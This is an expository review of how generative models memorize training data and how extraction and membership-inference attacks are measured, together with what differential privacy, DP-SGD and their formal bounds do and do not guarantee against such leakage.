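# Differential Privacy and Empirical Defences Against Memorization in Generative Models

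## Memorization, extraction and differential privacy: the basic ideas

A generative model is a computer program that produces text, images or other material after training on a large collection of examples. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens so far. Training adjusts the model's numerical weights to make the text in the collection more probable. This is meant to teach the model general patterns, but the weights can also encode some passages specifically enough for the model to reproduce them. This matters when the collection holds private e-mails, medical notes or copyrighted books.

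Developers respond with heuristic defences and differential privacy (DP). Heuristic defences are practical measures, such as deleting duplicate documents or filtering outputs, and the evidence that they work comes from tests. DP is a mathematical property of the training procedure that limits how much any single record can change the result. Comparing the two requires terms for describing leakage and an exact statement of what DP guarantees.

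### Memorization and extraction

*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) defines memorization as the encoding of specific training sequences in a model's weights, so that the model gives those sequences very high probability. Extraction means getting the model to output them. Between about 2019 and 2021, researchers extracted phone numbers and usernames from language models, and later work has mostly refined how to count such cases.

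The most common way to count extracted passages uses greedy completion. A researcher takes 100 tokens from a document known to be in the training data, prompts the model with the first 50, and lets it continue by greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. If the model's next 50 tokens match the document exactly, the passage counts as extracted. The test takes little compute and gives the same result every time.

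In practice, text is usually generated by sampling, which draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so one prompt can lead to many continuations. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, showed that the greedy test can miss a passage that sampling reproduces. For one passage, greedy decoding on Pythia 12B, an open model with 12 billion weights, reproduced the first 36 tokens of the continuation. The true next token ranked second, so greedy decoding chose a different one, and the rest of the output diverged from the original. Under sampling, the same model produced the whole passage 16.2% of the time.

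They therefore call a passage (n, p)-extractable if n independent attempts produce the exact text at least once with probability p or more. Where a single attempt succeeds with probability q, the condition is

1 − (1 − q)^n ≥ p

With q = 0.162, 14 attempts give a better than 90% chance of generating the passage at least once. We can calculate q without making any attempts by running the model once over the passage and multiplying the probabilities it assigns to the successive tokens.

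On 10,000 passages from the Enron e-mails, a set of corporate messages in Pythia's training data, the greedy rate for the 2.8-billion-weight model was 1.3%, while sampling could extract at most 9.04%, however many attempts were made. Because enough attempts might produce a passage by luck, Hayes and colleagues also tested e-mails from outside the training data. After 500,000 attempts per passage, at p = 0.9, the rate was 0.3% for the unseen e-mails and 4.4% for the training e-mails, so luck explains little of the extraction. The greedy test can also overstate the risk from a user with few queries. At p = 0.5, the sampled rate for the same model reaches the greedy rate only after 17 attempts.

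Both counts require an exact match, so a copy with one changed comma fails. Near-verbatim matching accepts any continuation that is within a small number of token insertions, deletions or replacements of the original. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *How much more extraction risk do we find when we count near-verbatim*, illustrate this with a sentence from *The Great Gatsby* and the model Llama 1 13B. The greedy continuation ends in an ellipsis where the book has a full stop, so it fails the exact test. Under sampling, the ellipsis version has probability 0.1477, the exact text 0.1431, and a third version, two edits away from the original, 0.0671. The chance of getting one of the three is 0.3579, two and a half times the chance of getting the exact text.

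Adding up the probabilities of every near-copy is infeasible. For a 50-token passage and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than a trillion sequences lie within two substitutions of the original. Cooper and colleagues therefore search only the most probable continuations, which gives a lower bound on the true risk. They counted a passage as extractable when its probability was at least 0.001. The share of Wikipedia passages extractable from OLMo 2 32B rose from 1.42% with exact matching to at least 2.57% with near matching. For some passages in their experiments, the probability of an exact copy was zero and that of a near-copy was above 0.85.

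### Membership inference and counterfactual memorization

A model can also leak information about its training data without reproducing any of it. If a hospital trains a model on the records of patients with one disease, the fact that a person's record was in the data is sensitive because it reveals their diagnosis. Membership inference is the attempt to determine from a model's behaviour whether a particular record was in its training data. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, define it as a game. A challenger trains a model, then flips a coin to decide whether to give the attacker a record from the training set or a fresh record from the same source. The attacker can query the model and guesses which kind of record it was.

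The simplest attack uses the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a given record. Training lowers the loss on the training data, so a low loss suggests that a record was in the training set. On a standard image classifier, this attack guessed membership correctly 60% of the time, but it was right only 48% of the time among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where the evidence of membership should be strongest.

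Average accuracy hides that sort of failure, and it can also hide the opposite. Carlini and colleagues compare an attack that identifies a known 0.1% of users perfectly and guesses at random on everyone else with an attack that is right 50.05% of the time on any given user. Both attacks have the same average accuracy, but the first is a serious breach of a few people's privacy, while the second is useless. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate (the share of members that the attack correctly flags) at a low false-positive rate (the share of non-members that it wrongly flags), such as 0.1%. By this measure, the loss attack on the image classifier finds no members.

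In their own attack, LiRA, the attacker trains many additional models, some with the record in question and some without it, then checks which group's losses on that record better match the target model's loss. At low false-positive rates, LiRA found ten times as many training-set members as earlier attacks.

With language models, training so many comparison models takes a lot of compute, and the evidence is less settled. Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, ran LiRA on models of up to a billion weights. It succeeded, but in practical settings its score stayed below 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Researchers often evaluate tests that need less compute on members and non-members from collections that differ slightly in content, so an attack may pick up that difference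 instead of any trace of training. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CheckMIABench*, point to "blind" methods that do far better than published attacks on the same benchmarks without using the model at all, so a high score on such a benchmark is poor evidence that the model leaked anything.

Counterfactual memorization turns the with-and-without comparison into a measure for each record. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define it for a record x as

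mem(x) = (average performance on x of models trained with x) − (average performance on x of models trained without x)

Performance here means the share of tokens in x that the model predicts correctly from the tokens before them. To estimate the averages, the researchers trained 400 small language models per dataset, each on a random quarter of the documents. For each document, they compared the models trained on it with those that were not. A news item in capital letters scored 0.65. Two stock option reports, nearly identical apart from the company and the figures, scored about 0.04. Removing one templated report changes little because the model learns the same wording from the similar reports that remain.

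Unlike extraction, the counterfactual score separates rare text from common text. A passage with a thousand copies in the training data may be very easy to extract and still have a counterfactual score near zero. *TRAP* (2026), a paper on reducing memorization, points out that everything a model would learn about x from the rest of the data cancels in the subtraction. The drawback is that a precise estimate requires training many models. One pair, trained on the two halves of a random split, gives an estimate that is right on average but noisy.

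### The definition of differential privacy

DP starts from the same comparison. Take two runs of a training algorithm on identical data, except that one dataset contains a certain record and the other lacks it. Training involves chance, so each run has a range of possible results with a probability for each. DP requires these two sets of probabilities to be close. In the form that Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues (2023), in *How to DP-fy ML*, give, a randomized algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ by the addition or removal of one record, and for every set S of possible outcomes,

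Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The set S can be any set of outputs, such as all trained models that complete a certain sentence with a certain phone number. Suppose training produces such a model with probability 1 in 1,000 when the record is absent. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, the probability is at most about 2.7 in 1,000 when the record is present. With ε = 8, the factor e^ε is about 2,981, and the inequality puts almost no limit on the same event. At ε = 0, every outcome would have the same probability with or without the record, so the algorithm could learn nothing from its data. Analysts who publish simple statistics usually choose an ε below 1, while values up to 10 are common in deep learning.

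δ allows for a small failure of the ε bound. In the worst case, an algorithm could reveal each record with probability δ, which would reveal δ × n records on average from a dataset of n. Ponomareva and colleagues therefore repeat the usual advice to keep δ far below 1/n.

The strength of the guarantee depends on what counts as a "record". It may be one document, one image or everything a person contributed, and this choice is called the privacy unit. The same ε protects a person far less when the unit is a single e-mail and that person wrote hundreds. Some papers also define neighbouring datasets by replacing a record instead of adding or removing one, which makes the guarantee roughly twice as strong for the same ε.

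Three consequences of the definition recur throughout the literature:

- Composition: privacy costs add up when several procedures use the same data. By the basic rule, two procedures with ε = 1 each have a joint ε of 2, and the δs add in the same way.
- Post-processing: no later computation can weaken the guarantee as long as it does not go back to the private data. A developer can draw a million samples from a model trained with DP at no further privacy cost to the training records.
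- Group privacy: the guarantee for several records together is weaker than for one. If a person contributed 20 examples and each has ε = 2, the person has ε = 40, and δ grows even faster, in this case from 10⁻²⁴ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁶.

### One step of DP-SGD

Most neural networks learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). For each example, the algorithm computes a gradient, a list with one number per weight showing how the loss on that example would change if that weight changed. It averages the gradients over a small batch of examples and moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

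In *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016) present DP-SGD, an algorithm that adds noise during training. They explain that training a deep network normally and adding noise to the finished weights fails, because nobody has a useful bound on how far one record can move those weights, and enough noise to cover the worst case would ruin the model.

1. The algorithm samples a batch, including each record independently with a small fixed probability. Call the expected batch size L.
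2. It computes a separate gradient g for each example in the batch.
3. It clips each gradient to a maximum length C, replacing g with g / max(1, ‖g‖/C). With C = 1, a gradient of length 50 shrinks to length 1, and one of length 0.3 stays as it is.
4. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate, and divides by L.
5. It updates the weights, moving them against this noisy average by an amount that the learning rate sets.
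6. A separate calculation, the privacy accountant, adds the cost of the step to the running total.

The third item makes the fourth possible. Noise can hide a record only if it is large compared with the difference the record makes. The sensitivity of a computation is the greatest difference any one record can make. A count of records has sensitivity 1, but the sensitivity of a sum of incomes has no limit, because one person's income could be arbitrarily large. A sum of gradients has the same problem, since an unusual record can produce an enormous gradient, and no fixed amount of noise would cover every case. After clipping, one record changes the sum by at most C, so the algorithm can scale the noise to C.

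Each example's gradient must be clipped before the gradients are averaged. In ordinary training, engineers sometimes clip the batch's average gradient to keep learning stable, but one very large gradient could still determine nearly all of that average. The choice of C is a compromise, because a low value distorts the gradients of unusual examples and a high value requires more noise.

Basic composition would give a bound on privacy loss too large to be useful over thousands of such steps, so much of the progress in DP-SGD has come from better accounting. Abadi and colleagues give an example with a 1% sampling probability, σ = 4, δ = 10⁻⁵ and 10,000 steps. The best general composition theorem of the time gave ε ≈ 9.34, while their method, which tracks the distribution of the Gaussian noise more closely, gave ε ≈ 1.26 for the same algorithm and model. A reported ε is thus an upper limit on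 the privacy loss, and the actual loss may be lower. These calculations assume that batches are sampled randomly, but many real training runs shuffle the data instead.

The resulting guarantee holds against an attacker who knows the algorithm and has the finished weights, and even against one who controls all the other training records.

### Proofs and tests

Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, use a deliberately absurd "defence" to show how tests and proofs differ. It outputs 1 if one particular person's record is in the dataset and 0 if it is not, so that person has no privacy. Yet in a membership attack over a dataset of 50,000 records, the true-positive rate can exceed the false-positive rate by at most 1 in 50,000, which makes the defence look excellent. Reporting results at a low false-positive rate does not help, because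 results are still averaged over everyone. Aerni and colleagues therefore recommend testing the most vulnerable records, or artificial records (canaries) that the evaluator plants in the data to stand in for them.

The definition of DP rules out the same scheme. The output is always 1 when the record is present and never 1 when it is absent, so no finite ε satisfies the inequality unless δ is 1. The probabilities in the definition come only from the algorithm's randomness. The bound must hold for every dataset and every record, so a developer cannot satisfy it by adding thousands of safe records to offset one person's exposure.

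Similarly, a successful attack demonstrates a leak, but a failed one leaves open whether a better attack would have worked. *Empirical Privacy Variance* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "empirical privacy" for what memorization tests measure in a model's behaviour, as distinct from the formal guarantee. Such a test covers only the attacks and records that the testers chose, while a DP proof covers every attack within its assumptions. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2025) stresses that this includes attacks nobody knew of when the system went into use.

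Those assumptions include the privacy unit and a match between the algorithm in the proof and the code that ran. Even a correct proof can guarantee very little privacy. Aerni and colleagues mention deployments with guarantees as weak as ε = 50, where the factor e^ε is about 5 × 10²¹.

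## What differential privacy proves about extraction

The definition of DP limits how far one record can change the probability of any result of training. In membership inference, the result of interest is the attacker's verdict. Let S be the set of trained models that lead a given attacker to answer "member". If the record was in the training data, the probability of S is the attack's true-positive rate (TPR). If the record was absent, the probability of S is the false-positive rate (FPR). Putting both into the definition gives

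TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, trace this reading of DP as a limit on statistical tests to Wasserman and Zhou (2010). The inequality covers every membership attack, whatever its method or computing power. With ε = 2 and a negligible δ, an attack that wrongly flags 0.1% of non-members can correctly flag at most 0.74% of members. With ε = 8 and the same false-positive rate, the bound is almost 3, which places no limit on a probability.

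### From membership to extraction

An attacker who tests for membership already has the record. In extraction, the attacker wants to recover a missing part of it. Suppose a training document contains the words "my door code is" followed by a random four-digit PIN, and the attacker knows everything in the training data except those four digits.

A model trained without this document holds no information about the PIN, so an attacker who studies the model and then guesses once is right with probability 1 in 10,000. The baseline guess probability, κ, is this chance of guessing the secret without access to a model trained on it.

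Now add the document. For any particular number, such as 4071, DP limits how often the attacker names it to e^ε times the earlier probability, plus δ. The same limit applies to whichever number the document contains. Averaging over the 10,000 equally likely PINs gives

success ≤ e^ε × κ + δ

An attacker with m guesses succeeds if the secret is anywhere on the list, and κ is then the combined probability of the m most likely values. Only guesses on the final list count towards m. The attacker may send the model any number of prompts, adapt each one to earlier answers, or read the weights directly, because all of this is post-processing of the trained model.

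κ has to include whatever the attacker knows from elsewhere. Stock, Shilov and colleagues (2022), in *Defending against Reconstruction Attacks with Rényi Differential Privacy*, give the example of a ten-digit phone number: an attacker who knows the area code has only seven digits left to guess. The bound is also an average over possible secrets. Someone who always names 4071 will be right about a person whose PIN is 4071, with or without a model.

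Under pure DP, where δ = 0, a second limit follows from applying the definition to failure. Without the document, the attacker fails with probability at least 1 − κ. That can be at most e^ε times the probability of failing with the document, so the attacker must still fail with probability at least e^(−ε)(1 − κ). Together, the two limits give

success ≤ min(1, e^ε × κ, 1 − e^(−ε)(1 − κ))

The table applies this formula to an attacker who has one guess.

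| Secret | κ | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten random digits | 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 7.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 5.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Seven random digits | 10⁻⁷ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.00030 |
| Random four-digit PIN | 0.0001 | 0.00027 | 0.00074 | 0.0055 | 0.30 |
| Yes/no diagnosis, guessed at 50% | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.991 | 0.9998 |

At ε = 8, an attacker's chance of recovering ten random digits is at most about 3 in 10 million, but the limit for a PIN is 30%, or 89% if the attacker has three guesses. The diagnosis has little protection even at ε = 2, where the attacker could be right up to 93% of the time. If ε is defined by replacing one record instead of adding or removing one, that limit is 88%.

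DP-SGD satisfies the definition only with a positive δ, which must be added to the figures in the table. With δ = 10⁻⁶, the limit for a ten-digit secret at ε = 8 rises from 0.3 to 1.3 in a million. A longer secret cannot bring the limit below δ.

### Where the bound comes from and how tight it is

The extraction bound grew out of research on reconstruction, in which an attacker tries to rebuild a whole training record. Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, studied an attacker who knows every training record except one. For simple models such as logistic regression, they could compute the missing record with a formula. For neural networks, they trained a second network to output the missing record from the first network's weights. They also studied how much DP is needed to stop such an attacker, which led to the first bounds that start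 from a baseline.

Stock and colleagues applied the idea to language models and measured secrets in bits. Guessing a b-bit secret blindly takes about 2^b tries. They showed that a long secret can leak more bits than a short one but a smaller share of its total, so length helps protect a secret. Noise that is too weak to hide whether a known record was in the training data can therefore still be enough to keep an attacker from recovering an unknown one. To test how tight their bound on leakage was, they trained 10,000 copies of a very simple language model on a single ten-digit number. The measured leakage was close to the bound across the noise levels they tried.

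These early bounds relied mainly on pure DP and on Rényi DP, a variant that uses a different measure of how far apart the two sets of outcomes are. Later work obtained tighter bounds from an algorithm's trade-off curve f. For each false-positive rate α, f(α) is a lower limit on the false-negative rate of any membership attack. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, proved that

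success ≤ 1 − f(κ)

holds alike for reconstructing a record, inferring one of its attributes and singling out the person it describes. The formulas with ε and δ are special cases, which use the curve that a single (ε, δ) pair implies. *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* (2023) had already estimated the risk for DP-SGD by simulation, and Kulynych and colleagues explain that those estimates approach their own bound as the number of simulated samples grows.

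The choice of analysis can greatly change the bound on an attacker's success. The US Census Bureau released state-level data from the 2020 census with ε = 10.6 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰. At the least favourable baseline, a standard calculation from these parameters allows an attacker's success rate to exceed the baseline by more than 99 percentage points. A calculation with Rényi DP lowers this limit to 73 points, and one with the trade-off curve lowers it to 52.

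Better analysis also lets a developer add less noise for the same protection. Kulynych and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model, to classify sentences by sentiment, and required that an attacker gain at most 15 percentage points over the baseline. Switching from the Rényi analysis to the trade-off curve raised the model's accuracy from 52% to 70%. But they warn that a developer can make the risk look small by choosing too low a baseline.

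Kulynych and colleagues conjectured that some algorithm meets their general bound exactly. Che and colleagues proved this for extraction with any baseline of the form m/N, where the attacker has m guesses at N equally likely values. Applied to the PIN, their construction is an algorithm that searches the data for documents with a door code. If it finds exactly one, it publishes the true PIN about 30% of the time and a random four-digit number otherwise. If it finds none or several, it publishes a random four-digit number. Adding the document makes the true PIN about 2,981 (e^8) times as likely to appear, so the algorithm satisfies DP with ε = 8. It also reveals the PIN about 30% of the time, the most the table allows.

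Nobody would train a language model this way, and the true risk from a model trained with DP-SGD may be far lower. But no argument from ε alone can prove a lower risk for the PIN.

### How unpredictable a secret must be

A developer may prefer to fix a tolerable risk and ask which secrets a given ε keeps below it. Che and colleagues answer in terms of min-entropy, H, which is −log2 of the probability of the most likely value. Under pure DP, an attacker with m guesses succeeds with probability at most τ whenever

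H ≥ ε × log2(e) + log2(m/τ)

Since log2(e) is about 1.44, each additional unit of ε requires about 1.44 more bits of unpredictability. Doubling the number of guesses requires one more bit, as does halving the tolerated risk.

A random four-digit PIN has log2(10,000) ≈ 13.3 bits. Suppose the developer tolerates a 1% risk that a single guess succeeds. At ε = 2, a secret needs 9.5 bits to stay within that limit, so the PIN is random enough. At ε = 8, a secret needs 18.2 bits, so the PIN is not, but a random six-digit code, with 19.9 bits, would be enough. The PIN stays within the 1% limit up to ε ≈ 4.6 for one guess and ε ≈ 2.3 for ten guesses.

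People often choose their own codes, and min-entropy depends only on the most popular choice. If the most popular PIN accounted for 10% of all choices, H would be 3.3 bits, however the other 90% were distributed. An attacker without access to the model could then guess that PIN and be right 10% of the time. At ε = 2, the upper bound on success with access to the model would be 74%.

The condition is sufficient for any distribution of secrets. When all values are equally likely and τ is at most one half, it is also necessary, because for any secret below the threshold, some algorithm satisfies the same ε but exceeds the tolerated risk. For uneven distributions, the condition can be too strict when the attacker has several guesses, because the second and third most likely values may be much less likely than the first. Using κ directly avoids this problem.

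Che and colleagues used a simulation to show that an attacker's success against a DP release depends on how easy the secret already was to guess. The attacker saw noisy counts released at ε = 1 and had four guesses. When the secret came from a very uneven distribution with a min-entropy of 2.5 bits, the attacker recovered it 41% of the time. This was within the 76% that the DP bound allowed, and four blind guesses would have succeeded 35.5% of the time without the release. When the secret had 10 bits of min-entropy, with all values equally likely, the attacker succeeded only 1% of the time.

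### The limit on counterfactual memorization

By the same reasoning, DP limits counterfactual memorization if performance is scored from 0 to 1, for example by the share of tokens predicted correctly.

Call the average score a when the record is absent from the training data and b when it is present. The definition of pure DP gives b ≤ e^ε × a. Applied to the shortfall from a perfect score, it gives 1 − a ≤ e^ε × (1 − b). The largest difference that satisfies both inequalities occurs at a = 1/(e^ε + 1) and b = e^ε/(e^ε + 1), so

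mem(x) ≤ (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1) = tanh(ε/2)

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. At ε = 1, the extreme case is a rise from 0.269 to 0.731, a difference of 0.462. The limit is 0.762 at ε = 2 and 0.964 at ε = 4. With a positive δ, it becomes δ + (1 − δ) × tanh(ε/2).

The capitalized news item that Zhang and colleagues measured had a counterfactual score of 0.65. Pure DP with an ε below about 1.55 for each document would have ruled out a score that high. At the values of ε common in deep learning, DP's upper limit on the score is so close to 1 that it excludes almost nothing.

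Che and colleagues proved that some algorithm reaches the limit exactly, even when the score depends only on the probabilities the model assigns to the record's own tokens. They also showed that the score must be bounded. The loss on a record can grow without bound as the model's probability for it approaches zero, so one record can change the average loss by an arbitrarily large amount at any fixed ε above zero.

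Only the extraction bound depends on the baseline κ, because it limits the final probability of success. The limit on counterfactual memorization applies to the difference made by training on the record, so it holds whether the record was easy or hard to predict. A ten-digit number can therefore have almost no chance of extraction at an ε for which the memorization limit is nearly 1.

### What repeated records do to the bounds

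All these results protect one privacy unit. If the unit is a document and the same PIN appears in k documents, group privacy replaces ε with kε under pure DP. Four copies at ε = 2 therefore put the PIN in the ε = 8 column of the table, and the limit on extraction goes from 0.07% to 30%. The entropy condition changes in the same way:

H ≥ k × ε × log2(e) + log2(m/τ)

With ε = 2, differential privacy guarantees that an attacker with one guess has at most a 1% chance of extracting a random four-digit PIN if it appears in at most two training documents. For a random ten-digit number, the limit is nine documents.

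The guarantee depends on how many records reveal the secret. These copies do not have to be identical, since group privacy covers any k records. An attacker who already has one of the copies gains nothing from the model. For that attacker, κ is close to 1, and Che and colleagues count this knowledge as part of the baseline, not as leakage from training.

For counterfactual memorization, replacing ε with kε for k copies gives a limit that no algorithm can reach. With two copies and ε = 1, the limit is tanh(1) ≈ 0.762, which corresponds to an average score that rises from 0.119 with no copy to 0.881 with two. But the ordinary guarantee also applies to each copy added in turn. The first copy can raise the score from 0.119 to at most 0.324. The second can then raise it to at most 0.751, because the shortfall from a perfect score can shrink by at most a factor of e. The total increase is therefore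 at most 0.632.

Che and colleagues proved that 0.632 is the exact maximum for any starting score. For an even number of copies, the formula is

1 − e^(−kε/2)

and for an odd number it is

1 − 2e^(−(k−1)ε/2)/(e^ε + 1)

An algorithm reaches these values if it counts the copies and publishes the count with a suitable kind of random noise. A simulation with two copies at ε = 1 gave 0.631.

The correction is modest and does little for rare secrets. When κ is so small that multiplying it by e^ε k times still gives a low probability, each copy can multiply the chance of extraction by e^ε, and the simple substitution is correct. For such a secret, removing a duplicate improves the guarantee as much as lowering the total ε by one copy's share.

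### Does differential privacy prevent extraction?

*Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, April 2026) argues that indistinguishability is neither sufficient nor necessary for preventing extraction. Indistinguishability means that nobody can tell whether a record was in the training data. DP provides guarantees about this property, and membership attacks test it. The paper therefore disputes the common assumption among researchers and developers that a DP guarantee, or the failure of membership attacks, is evidence that a model will not reproduce its training data.

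Their main argument is that DP limits how much more likely a text becomes because a record was in the training data, while harm from extraction depends on how likely the model is to output the text at all. A text that was already likely remains likely even if the record barely changes its probability. This matters most for copyright. A passage from a famous book may be easy to predict because many other sources quote it, but that does not give a company permission to reproduce it.

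The formal proof that DP is insufficient to prevent extraction compares DP's upper limit on an attacker's advantage in telling two training sets apart with its upper limit on the chance of emission. For every ε, the limit on emission is higher once the baseline exceeds 1/3. This does not fully establish the conclusion, because comparing upper limits does not show that any model reaches them. A simple example does establish it. If a training algorithm ignores its data and always returns a program that outputs one well-known line from a novel, the algorithm satisfies DP with ε = 0, but anyone can extract the line.

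Conversely, training might raise the probability of a long passage from 10⁻³⁰ to 10⁻¹⁵. A membership attack could detect this change, but no realistic number of queries would produce the passage. Liu and colleagues compared the probabilities that a fine-tuned GPT-2 assigned to short fragments of the Enron e-mails with estimates of the fragments' prior probabilities. Some fragments were likely outputs even though training had raised their probability only slightly, while others remained unlikely even though training had raised their probability a great deal.

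The same distinction helps explain conflicting reports on whether membership scores predict extraction. A model's loss on a text reflects its absolute confidence, and in the GPT-2 experiments, scores based on loss alone predicted extraction fairly well. Scores that compare the loss with a reference model's, or adjust it for how easily the text compresses, measure something closer to the gain from training. These predicted extraction less well, even though the reference comparison was the best at identifying members.

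#### A direct limit on emission

Liu and colleagues propose a separate definition for models that users reach through an API, an interface that accepts prompts and returns text. The provider chooses a set of texts to protect. The API is (l, b)-inextractable if every attacker who can only send queries needs at least 2^b queries on average to obtain any protected sequence of l tokens. The easiest sequence takes about 1,000 queries when b = 10, and at least one sequence comes out on the first attempt when b = 0.

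Equivalently, b is −log2 of the highest probability that a single query produces a protected sequence. To estimate that probability, the researchers run the model over each protected text and record the rank of the correct token at every position. A token that ranks third cannot have a probability above 1/3, because two others are at least as likely. Changing the sampling temperature does not alter the ranking, and an attacker who restricts sampling to the top three tokens can get close to 1/3 but not past it. Multiplying the limits for each token gives an upper limit on the probability of the whole sequence. If 48 tokens in a 50-token passage rank first and two rank second, the limit is 1/4, and b is 2.

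This calculation needs one pass over each text and covers every choice of temperature and truncation. It is deliberately pessimistic, since a real attacker does not know the rank of each correct token and so cannot adjust the settings to match. But it may be too optimistic in assuming that the text preceding the sequence is the best possible prompt. That held in the researchers' experiments, though they have no proof that it always does.

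The guarantee also weakens as the protected set grows. If an attacker wants any one of M sequences, the guarantee can lose up to log2(M) bits, which is about 20 bits for a million sequences. A low b does not show that the model learned a text from its training data, since some passages from outside that data were also easy to extract. Unlike DP, inextractability is a property of one finished model and a named list of texts, so it gives no guarantee for a record that the provider left off the list.

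#### The reply: it depends on the baseline

In August 2026, Che and colleagues answered the claim that DP is insufficient by rearranging the extraction bound. If an algorithm satisfies pure DP and an attacker still succeeds with probability above τ, for τ up to one half, then the secret's baseline κ must be greater than e^(−ε) × τ. Any example of a private yet extractable model must therefore involve a secret with a baseline above that threshold. For secrets below it, DP does limit the absolute chance of extraction.

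The required baseline κ depends heavily on ε. At ε = 2, an attacker can succeed more than 10% of the time only if κ exceeds 1.35%, and few people would call a secret with that baseline well hidden. At ε = 8, κ need only exceed about 1 in 30,000, and a random four-digit PIN is already easier to guess than that. The reply is therefore strong for small ε or long random secrets, but much weaker for a developer who trains at ε = 8 and worries about short identifiers.

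The two papers also study different games. In the game of Che and colleagues, the attacker knows the beginning of a document and tries to guess its secret ending. The attacker can prompt the model without limit, and only the number of final guesses counts. Che and colleagues average success over the secret's possible values. Liu and colleagues count queries instead. Their attacker wins if the model emits any protected sequence in any context, and the sequence need not be secret. They also measure success for the most exposed text in the protected set rather than averaging over possible secrets.

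Che and colleagues acknowledge that the games are not equivalent. Their result applies to an example from Liu and colleagues only if that example can be restated as an attack on a secret ending after a fixed beginning. If it can, the difference in context supports Che and colleagues' argument, because a sequence that counts in any context is at least as easy to produce by chance as one that must follow a particular beginning, so its baseline is at least as high.

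The papers do not conflict over famous passages. κ is high for such a passage, so the extraction bound allows a model to emit it frequently, and a provider who wants to prevent this needs some measure other than DP. Che and colleagues also agree that a model can reveal membership without being extractable. They construct such models, along with others that leak text while passing common audits.

Both papers agree that having to estimate κ is a practical difficulty. For random digits, κ follows from the number of digits, but for an e-mail or a page of clinical notes, it depends on how predictable the wording is and on what every other available document reveals. Che and colleagues had this problem even with artificial secrets they sampled from a language model. The bound requires the probability of the most likely alternative, but an easy shortcut is to use the probability the model assigns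 to the actual secret. In one set of 240 secrets, this shortcut wrongly placed 140 above the entropy threshold.

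## What the guarantee leaves unprotected even when it holds

When a developer trains a model with DP, the proof is correct and the code has no bugs, the guarantee limits how much any one record can change the model. People often think it promises more. NIST, the US standards agency, gives the example of a software vendor who guarantees that nobody will be able to re-identify a person in the database, which is a broader promise than DP supports. Several kinds of harm can still occur even when the proof is valid.

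### One address in many records

Suppose Anna's home address appears in 12 token sequences of the training data, which come from five documents written by Anna, her brother and a clerk at a delivery company. An attacker knows which city she lives in. The city has a million equally likely addresses, so the baseline probability κ of guessing hers is one in a million.

The developer reports ε = 2. Under pure DP, group privacy and the extraction bound give very different limits for different privacy units.

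| Privacy unit | Units containing the address | ε for the address | Limit on success with one guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence | 12 | 24 | None |
| Document | 5 | 10 | 2.2% |
| User | 3 | 6 | 0.04% |

If Anna alone had written the address, the user-level limit would be about 7 in a million, however often she repeated it. Sequence-level protection is much weaker here, but sequences are a convenient unit because training code already cuts text into them. Google used sequences as the unit for VaultGemma, a language model it trained with DP from the start.

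People also contribute very different amounts of text. Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, counted the Enron e-mails by sender. The median sender had two e-mails in the training set, the mean was 13.2, and one sender had 5,049. At ε = 1 per e-mail, the basic group-privacy rule gives that sender a guarantee of only ε = 5,049. Tighter rules exist for DP-SGD, but heavy contributors still get less protection.

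Chua and colleagues tested two ways to give every sender the same guarantee. One keeps at most k e-mails per sender and adds enough noise to hide k records. The other changes DP-SGD so that each step samples senders instead of e-mails, averages the gradients from each sender's e-mails, and clips that average. Clipping gives every sender the same maximum effect on the summed gradients, whether the sender has two e-mails or 5,049.

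This protection makes the model worse at predicting text. Using the first method with k = 10, Chua and colleagues fine-tuned the small version of GPT-2 and measured its perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. On the Enron e-mails, perplexity was 19.5 without DP, 28.5 at ε = 8 and 35.2 at ε = 1. On a collection of book summaries, it rose only from 25.6 to 27.3 at ε = 1. The book dataset did not include authors' names, so the privacy unit was the book, and a writer with several books would have had weaker protection than the reported ε suggests.

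### What other people's data reveal

In 1954, researchers published the first statistics linking cigarettes to lung cancer deaths. *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (2022) considers a man born decades later who smokes today. An insurer can correctly infer that he has a higher risk of lung cancer and charge him more. The inference harms him, but the study cannot have disclosed his record, because he was not alive when the researchers collected their data.

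The same reasoning applies to a smoker who did take part. *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (2024) points out that the study would have reached the same conclusion without him. DP compares the outcome with his data to the outcome without it, and the researchers carry out the study in both cases. *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (2020) notes that a person might strongly prefer that they had not carried it out at all.

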